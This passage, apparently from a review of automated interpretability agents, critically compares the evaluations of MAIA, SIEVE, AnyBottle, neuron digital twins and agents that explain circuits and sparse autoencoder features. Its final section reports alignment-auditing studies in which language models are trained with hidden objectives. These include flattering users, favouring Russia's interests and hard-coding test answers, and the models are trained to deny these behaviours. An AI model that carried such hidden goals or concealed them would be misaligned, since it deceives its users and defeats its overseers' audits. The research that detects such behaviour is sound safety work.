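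The results agree with MAIA's own evaluation in two respects. First, MAIA beat MILAN, the 2022 captioning method, by 0.140 to 0.092 on ResNet-50 and 0.150 to 0.019 on the transformer, in an automated version of the test the researchers used to choose the five finalists. The transformer comparison puts MILAN at a disadvantage because it expects an activation map, which these transformer neurons don't have. Second, CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, did at least as well as MAIA on the convolutional network, as it had in the MAIA paper's appendix.

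The two evaluations differ on transformers, with MAIA far ahead of CLIP-Dissect on DINO but slightly behind it here. DINO learned from images without labels, while this transformer learned ImageNet's classes, which a list of common words may describe better. The measures differ too, since MAIA's predictive test compared pictures that fit a description very well with pictures that didn't fit at all, while the correlation also depends on photographs that activate the neuron moderately.

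Oikarinen and colleagues think this second difference explains much of MAIA's result. Methods that look only at the highest activations tend to give descriptions that are too specific for the rest of the range. They also found the methods built on language models less consistent, with very good descriptions for some neurons and poor ones for others. MAIA returned no description on its first attempt for about 10 of the 100 ResNet neurons and 20 of the 100 transformer neurons. Describing the ResNet neurons cost $65, and describing the transformer neurons cost $116. Describing a whole layer of ResNet-50 takes about 255 hours with MAIA and five minutes with CLIP-Dissect.

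This check removes both the image generator and the language model judge, but it depends on SigLIP, which helped to choose the photographs and supplied one set of priors. The winning method, Linear Explanations, also uses SigLIP to write its descriptions. Linear Explanations still comes first in both columns with the 1% prior, which are the fairer comparison, but SigLIP guided the sampling for those columns too. The correction removes any bias on average, but if SigLIP consistently overlooks a concept in some photographs, a sample of 90 will usually contain few of those photographs.

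The study covers only late layers of two classifiers. The workers were not experts, so they may have favoured simple descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that language model methods would do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to one thing each and are easier to describe from the top images alone.

### Testing a concept before accepting it

SAIA tests its conclusion before reporting it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) add a similar check to SIEVE, a simple labelling method without an agent. They point out that most methods describe every neuron, even those with no clear function. SIEVE therefore first compares each neuron's 99th-percentile activation with its median. It leaves out neurons with a low ratio, because they respond to most pictures in much the same way.

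For the remaining neurons, SIEVE crops the 20 highest-activating images to their active regions and groups similar crops together. CLIP picks the two phrases from a fixed list that best fit each group. Grouping lets a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes get separate labels for them, as long as both appear among the 20 images. Stable Diffusion then draws several pictures of each proposed concept, and the researchers measure the activation rate, the share of these pictures that activate the neuron strongly.

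In one example, SIEVE tested two descriptions suggested by the top images of a ResNet-18 neuron, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards activated the neuron 26% of the time and pictures of the coat 98%, so SIEVE kept only the coat. Unlike SAIA, SIEVE does not look for a better hypothesis after one fails.

On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect and 46.1% for MILAN. Ji and colleagues did not include MAIA in this comparison. SIEVE's lead is hard to interpret because SIEVE discards concepts with a low activation rate, and the comparison ranks the methods by that same measure.

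The output layer allows a more independent comparison because each neuron's correct label is its class name. SIEVE's labels had an average similarity of 0.791 to the class names, and CLIP-Dissect's had 0.787. With a different list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect led by 0.794 to 0.785. SIEVE's 28-point lead on the measure it optimises therefore almost disappears on a measure with known answers. Output neurons are easy to label, which leaves less room for improvement, but the contrast justifies the same caution about SAIA's predictiveness scores.

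The check also depends on the image generator. If Stable Diffusion drew a collar with every bow tie, a unit that detects collars would pass as a bow-tie unit. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data may influence the pictures. The check changes only the input, although they describe it as an intervention, so it can't show how the neuron affects the rest of the network, which Huang and colleagues asked about.

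### MAIA as a naming tool

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses MAIA in building concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that decide through a layer of concepts people are meant to understand. It draws on a pool of 8,192 features from a sparse autoencoder, adding one at a time until the classifier nearly matches an ordinary "teacher" network. This takes 34 features on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and 447 for classifying photographs of skin lesions.

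MAIA then names the selected features. Running an agent on thousands of features would take too much compute, but a few dozen are manageable. The researchers used OpenMAIA, a 2025 open-source version, with Qwen3-VL-8B as both the agent and the model that describes images. Everything ran on local machines, including the FLUX.1 models that generate and edit the pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues had tried three earlier open vision-language models in MAIA, but those models wrote code that did not run and could take in only one image at a time. By 2026, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, could at least complete the agent loop.

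The exemplar images did not fit into the small model's context window, so the agent starts from a written summary of the top four. The prompt also lets it answer without running any experiment if the exemplars seem decisive, which is passive labelling from a text summary. Stammer and colleagues warn the agent several times not to treat the examples in its instructions as evidence. Copying those examples was one of the faults the MAIA researchers found in weaker backbones in 2024.

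Nobody scored the names MAIA gave the features, and the classifier's accuracy is not evidence that they are right, because MAIA names the features only after AnyBottle has selected them. One published name is probably wrong. MAIA called an Imagenette feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it show a gripped handle that more plausibly belongs to a chainsaw. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the name is more specific than the pattern supports. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same fault in methods focused on top activations.

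Stammer and colleagues measured how consistent each feature is, meaning how similar the images are that activate it most. But a consistent feature can still have an inaccurate name. The fuel-nozzle feature, for example, responds to handles that look fairly alike. Measures like this may not track how well people can describe a feature, either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared common quality measures for vision sparse autoencoders with its explain-and-simulate score, which it had validated in a user study. The measures correlated neither with that score nor with one another. The score may also miss things, because the explainer and the simulator see only captions of image patches. If the captions leave out collars, neither can use collars to explain a feature.

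Stammer and colleagues argue that agents probably name concepts more accurately than simple matching with CLIP. The crowdsourced results don't support this for ordinary neurons, and nobody has tested it on AnyBottle's features. The researchers recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for 34 features but much more work for 447.

### Neurons in a monkey's brain

Neuroscientists face the same labelling problem with real neurons. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, mostly respond to edges at particular angles, and simple formulas describe them well. No comparable formula exists for V4, a later area whose cells respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe both kinds of cell in words. The team includes Tamar Rott Shaham, a lead author of the MAIA paper.

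An experimenter can show a monkey only a limited number of pictures, so the researchers worked with digital twins. A digital twin is a network trained to predict the responses of a recorded neuron, and it can process any number of pictures. Each neuron went through the following steps:

1. The twin predicted the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet images, and the researchers kept the 15 with the highest predictions. If the neuron had a high enough baseline activity for pictures to suppress it, they also kept the 15 lowest.
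2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's vision-language model, wrote a detailed caption for each image. It then read the captions, without the images, and wrote a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron.
3. Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 varied prompts, and Google's generator Imagen 4.0 drew the pictures.
4. The researchers rotated, shifted and slightly rescaled each picture to find the version with the strongest effect, because a V1 neuron responds only to edges at its preferred angle.
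5. The twin predicted the response to these pictures, and the researchers ranked it among the responses to the 1.2 million images.

Lad and colleagues call the procedure closed-loop, but each step runs once and a failed test never leads to a new hypothesis. They leave for future work a version that, like MAIA, chooses its own next experiments.

The table gives the percentage of neurons for which a picture produced a response in the most extreme 5% or 1%, in the direction the hypothesis predicted. The random pictures went through the same rotations and shifts.

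| Area and predicted effect | Neurons | Extreme 5%: from hypothesis | Extreme 5%: random | Extreme 1%: from hypothesis | Extreme 1%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excited | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, suppressed | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, excited | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, suppressed | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

The percentages for the hypotheses count each neuron's best picture, which makes the test lenient. By definition, one random ImageNet image in 20 lands in the top 5%, so if the control had also kept the best of 15 random pictures, about 54% of the neurons would have passed by chance, even without rotation. The reported 8.8% therefore suggests that the control used far fewer pictures or a stricter rule. One of the paper's figures plots medians, and if both percentages are based on medians, the comparison is fair and the result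 is stronger than it looks. Even on the lenient reading, only about 14% of neurons would reach the top 1% by chance before rotation, compared with the 84.4% reported for V4.

In the same paper, Lad and colleagues also calculated how similar each pair of neurons was, first from the responses to their top natural images and then from the responses to the generated ones. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. For 96% of V1 neurons, at least one picture based on the description of what excites them reached the top 5% of responses, but the pictures preserve little of how the neurons differ from one another. Words such as "fine diagonal stripes" may be too coarse to separate neurons tuned to slightly different angles.

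The method rediscovered that V1 neurons respond to edges, spatial frequency and contrast, which Lad and colleagues regard as a check against known facts. This check is useful but lenient, because the prompt asks Gemini to report orientation and contrast.

Lad and colleagues state the shared-blind-spot objection more directly than the earlier papers on agents. Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin all learned from data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet, and the search for extreme images used ImageNet too. A feature common in ImageNet is easy to caption, easy to draw and easy for the twin to represent, so their results may agree without capturing how the monkey's neuron responds. The random pictures passed through the same twin and did much worse, which shows that the hypotheses carry information about the twin's responses. It is unknown whether that information holds for other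 pictures, such as scientific images or paintings. The researchers suggest testing such pictures with twins built on networks that learned from different data.

The V4 twin illustrates this concern. It consists of a ResNet-50 pretrained on images, with its weights fixed, and one weighted sum of its features per neuron, fitted to the recordings. Strictly speaking, the V4 descriptions therefore describe directions inside a ResNet-50, the kind of network that MAIA and CLIP-Dissect also describe.

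Lad and colleagues used the recordings only to train and check the twins. They compared each twin's predictions with recorded responses to pictures it had not seen in training, and kept the neuron if the correlation was above 0.4. This left 84% of the recorded V1 neurons and 52% of those in V4, so the 96.1% for V4 is about half of all the neurons recorded there. At a correlation of 0.4, a twin accounts for only 16% of the variation in a neuron's average response. Other researchers have used similar twins to design pictures, shown them to live animals and confirmed the predictions, but nobody has yet done this with the pictures made from the descriptions. Lad and colleagues call that experiment an essential next step.

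## The same loop in language models and its adoption by auditors (2025 to 2026)

By 2026, several groups had built agents like MAIA for language models. Haklay and colleagues, three of whom had worked on both FIND and MAIA, used theirs to study whether an agent that chooses its own experiments describes a component better than a model that reads a fixed set of results. MAIA's ablations had left this question open.

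### Explaining the parts of a circuit

Their agent explains circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task inside a larger network. The best-known example performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to a 2022 analysis of GPT-2 Small, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

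Programs can already find many of the components that belong to a circuit, but working out what each one does still takes researchers a long time. Haklay and colleagues therefore give their agent the list of components and ask only for the explanations. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and has three main tools:

- The logit lens translates a component's output into words. A language model carries a vector for each token through its layers and converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an intermediate vector $h$, as $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where LN rescales the vector and the matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If a head's output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, the head is pushing the model towards "Mary".
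- Activation patching changes a component. The tool runs the model on two prompts, replaces the component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measures how the predicted probabilities move.
- Attention patterns list how much weight a head gives to each earlier token.

Activation patching lets the agent test what a component contributes to the rest of the network, a test MAIA lacked. The agent's instructions require it to run this test.

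For each component, the agent starts with 20 example prompts and some logit lens and attention results. In each round it analyses the latest results, lists several hypotheses and requests new experiments, often on prompts it wrote itself. It stops when it considers one hypothesis proven. A separate call to Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

The paper prints part of a run on head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers. In the starting results, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything, with weights of 0.81 to 0.87 in the first three prompts. The agent listed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever is not acting, and that it attends to names early in the sentence. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient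 of an action and doesn't respond to companies, and that disabling the head lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16.

### Six published analyses as the answer key

To score such answers, Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits that people had already analysed:

| Task | Subject model | What the model has to predict | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | Who receives the drink | 18 heads | 6 |
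| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Who receives the drink | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | An end year later than the start year | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | The last letter of an acronym | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | The colour of one object in a list | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | What a given box contains | 64 heads | 4 |

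An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Each published analysis sorts its components into groups and describes what each group does. GPT-5, acting as judge, reads one of the agent's descriptions and picks the published description that fits it best. The researchers report three measures:

1. Component functionality accuracy is the share of components for which the judge picks the group that the component belongs to.
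2. Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's own groups. The judge matches each group's description to a published one, which gives every component in the group a predicted label. If $r_j$ of the $n_j$ components in group $j$ get the correct label, the score for $m$ groups is the average of these shares:

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1}+\frac{r_2}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

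3. Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and needs no judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whichever way gives the most agreement, then counts the components in matching groups. If the published groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E} and the agent's are {A, B} and {C, D, E}, four of the five components match, for a score of 80%.

For comparison, the researchers built a one-shot system that does not choose its experiments. It runs every tool on ten of the prompts, using randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for the patching, and Claude Opus 4.1 writes the descriptions after reading the results once.

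The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Both systems came reasonably close to the published analyses, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system. Similarly, on FIND, GPT-4's experiments had not improved its score on concepts once it had a useful list of starting words.

Some of the agreement is easy to achieve. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a judge that always picked that group would score 63% on the first measure. The same strategy would score 67% in the greater-than circuit.

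### When the answer key is incomplete

Haklay and colleagues then examined how meaningful such scores are. One problem is that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete, as with the "previous-token" head that mostly attends elsewhere. A larger case came from entity tracking, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. The published analysis describes the group of 40 as "value fetcher" heads, which find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Both systems described several of these heads differently, so the researchers measured all 40 on 500 prompts.

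Some heads fit the published description well, such as head 3 in layer 18, which attended most strongly to the correct object in 89% of prompts. Head 5 in layer 24 did so in 17%, and in 66% of prompts its output most strongly promoted a wrong object from the list. Of the 40 heads, 28 attended most strongly to the correct object in fewer than half of the prompts. A head can still help without attending to the correct object every time, but one sentence can't describe all 40 accurately. An agent graded against the published description would have lost marks for describing head 5 correctly. Four members of the team that made the correction had also worked on the original analysis.

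### Better experiments that earn no credit

Another problem is that the scores compare only final answers, not how a system reached them. The agent's run on head 9 of layer 9 included careful tests of how far its hypothesis generalised, which the one-shot system could not run. Haklay and colleagues consider this a key advantage of the agent and note that their evaluation does not directly reward it.

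The point is fair, but it would be stronger if the better experiments had produced better descriptions. They may have, without affecting the score, because the judge only chooses among a few published descriptions. For example, the agent's final answer on head 9 adds that the head is specific to people, which the published description does not mention. It also claims that the head carries structural information rather than particular names, although in the published account name movers copy names. The judge would probably match the answer to the name movers whether or not either claim is true.

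A predictive test could settle this. If the agent is right that the head ignores companies, the head's attention should drop on new sentences about companies, whereas a description without that detail would predict no drop. The researchers did not score the two systems' descriptions on new prompts, so the agent's extra work may have improved details that the scores don't measure, or it may have improved nothing.

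### A circuit that the model already knew

The most serious problem is that the model may have memorized the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect object circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their roles. The printed answer correctly places all 16 heads from five of the six published groups, but wrongly adds two others. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

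This was not obvious from the agent's runs. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and it still made mistakes. The one-shot system used a published term once, when it described head 9 of layer 9 as following a "name mover" pattern.

Claude did not recognise the entity tracking circuit, but it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one from a single example prompt. An informed guess like this can score well when there are only three or four descriptions to match.

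To find out whether Claude was reading its evidence or relying on memory, the researchers corrupted the tool results. They shuffled each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the systems see the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ they see only shuffled ones. The researchers tested $\alpha$ at 0 and from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the indirect object task, with three random seeds. For both systems, accuracy hardly changed at the lower levels and fell sharply only above 0.7.

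The sharp fall means that both systems used the evidence. The flat part is harder to interpret, because either memory or the remaining signal could explain it. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name an attention weight of 0.87. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the name keeps about 0.35, while the shuffled copy adds about 0.52 to some other token. In a single prompt, the wrong token looks more important. But if the shuffling picks a different token in each prompt, only the recipient's name stands out repeatedly, and someone who read ten prompts carefully could still find the pattern.

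Haklay and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot fully explain the results, and the test supports no stronger claim. The agent's instructions give each head's layer and number, so real evidence could also help Claude recall a role described in its training data. Renumbering the heads would have tested this directly.

### Circuits that nobody has published

A safer approach is to test agents on circuits that no paper describes. Khan and colleagues left two indirect object models out of their benchmark because an agent might already know the answer. Their agent, HyVE, also observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE writes another. Finally, it describes each component, assigns it one of five general roles, and infers the task that the whole circuit performs.

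| Backbone | Correct role | Component description | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The descriptions are a harder test than the roles, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The best backbones averaged just under 0.6 on descriptions, where a partly correct answer earns half a mark.

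The stronger backbones usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed later, through incomplete test plans, code that did not run, or hypotheses they left unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only about half of its code ran.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that memorisation is again a concern for circuits of this kind.

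### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no answer key at all. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely affect the model. A head has two parts that can be exchanged separately: the KQ part determines which tokens it attends to, and the OV part determines what it writes into the vector that passes to later layers. For heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, the researchers swap each part in turn on 40 prompts and measure how far the model's predictions move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence that OpenAI had used for its replacement test:

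$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads with small distances together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which runs from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33.

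| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case, but their scores are close to zero or negative, and the agent again has no consistent lead over the one-shot system. The greater-than circuit is absent, presumably because all its heads belong to one group. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also matched the published groups better, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On the fifth, which used Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.03.

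Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept. It could help a researcher choose the best of several runs, which is useful because their results varied a lot between runs. But it checks only the grouping, not the descriptions. The published groups for entity tracking score 0.17, among the best in the table, even though many of the value fetchers do not behave as described.

### Refining descriptions of Gemma-2 features

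A second study, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), reports that experiments do improve descriptions. It describes InterpAgent, a system in which one agent finds features and another explains them. The study focuses mainly on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024.

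The explaining agent starts with a one-shot description, which a language model writes from the texts that activate the feature most. The agent then writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them, and scores the description on seven measures. Some measure how far apart the two sets of activations are, and others rely on a language model's judgement of how well the description fits the examples. The agent looks at the weakest scores, revises the description and repeats this up to four times. The final description is the one with the best average rank.

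| Backbone | One-shot description ranked first | A refined description ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

These figures don't establish Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's conclusion that refinement consistently beats the one-shot description. Each contest has one original description and up to four refinements. With four refinements, if all five descriptions were equally likely to come first, a refinement would win 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's, from only 60 features, is well within chance variation of it. GPT-4o mini's refinements won less than 80% of the time. The 80% is an upper figure, because four similar refinements have less chance of producing a winner than four separate attempts. If the refinements were nearly identical,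 the share expected by chance could fall towards 50%. A contest between only the original and the final refinement would have been easier to interpret.

The scores are also noisy. One feature's one-shot description referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the refinements improved on this by recognising that the feature responds to informal French. But the second and third refinements, which both describe informal French in discussions of technology, scored very differently on one measure. The prompts written for the second activated the feature 2.53 standard deviations more than their controls, while those for the third activated it 0.72 standard deviations less. With that much variation between near-identical descriptions, four extra attempts give refinement a large advantage.

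The system's more distinctive part is the agent that looks for features, since MAIA and the circuit agents must be told which component to study. The agent takes groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, and searches for features that separate them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran it on the ordinary neurons of a small model trained to have few connections, where it found two of the four neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. Explaining one feature with GPT-4o mini took 13 calls and cost $0.0061, compared with one call and $0.0002 for the one-shot description.

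The two studies do not contradict each other, because they compare different things:

| | Haklay and colleagues | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando |
|---|---|---|
| What the system describes | Heads and MLPs in a known circuit | Sparse autoencoder features |
| What the one-shot description uses | Results from all the tools, including patching | Texts that activate the feature most |
| How they score a description | Match with a published analysis | Rank on seven measures, which also guide the revisions |
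| Result | Agent and one-shot about equal | A refined description first for 64% to 83% of features |

The one-shot system for circuits already had experimental results and lacked only the ability to choose the next experiment. The one-shot description of a Gemma feature was written without experiments, so testing could improve it more. The gain is still uncertain, because the agent revises its descriptions to score well on the same measures used to compare it with the one-shot method. A similar problem affects SAIA's lead over agents without self-reflection.

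### From single components to hidden behaviour

Alignment auditors use similar agents to investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers look for it. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses, much as the AIA stuck to familiar words. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic cautions that these figures may be too favourable because it also used this task to develop the agent.

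Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. *AuditBench* and the earlier work on FIND and MAIA both use a language model that runs experiments with tools in a loop, and both test it on targets with a planted answer. The paper cites neither FIND nor MAIA, although it does cite a 2025 project by two people who had worked on FIND, so the similarities are not evidence of direct borrowing. The target has changed from one unit to the behaviour of a whole model, which may appear only in particular conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models not to admit to the hidden behaviour, whereas a FIND function returns its output for any input.

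The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can submit ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is correct. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's activations helped on some kinds of models, but the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind.

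Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's answer. When the agent had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, it never used it in two-thirds of runs. In another case, the model under audit had learned to fake solutions by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the behaviour.
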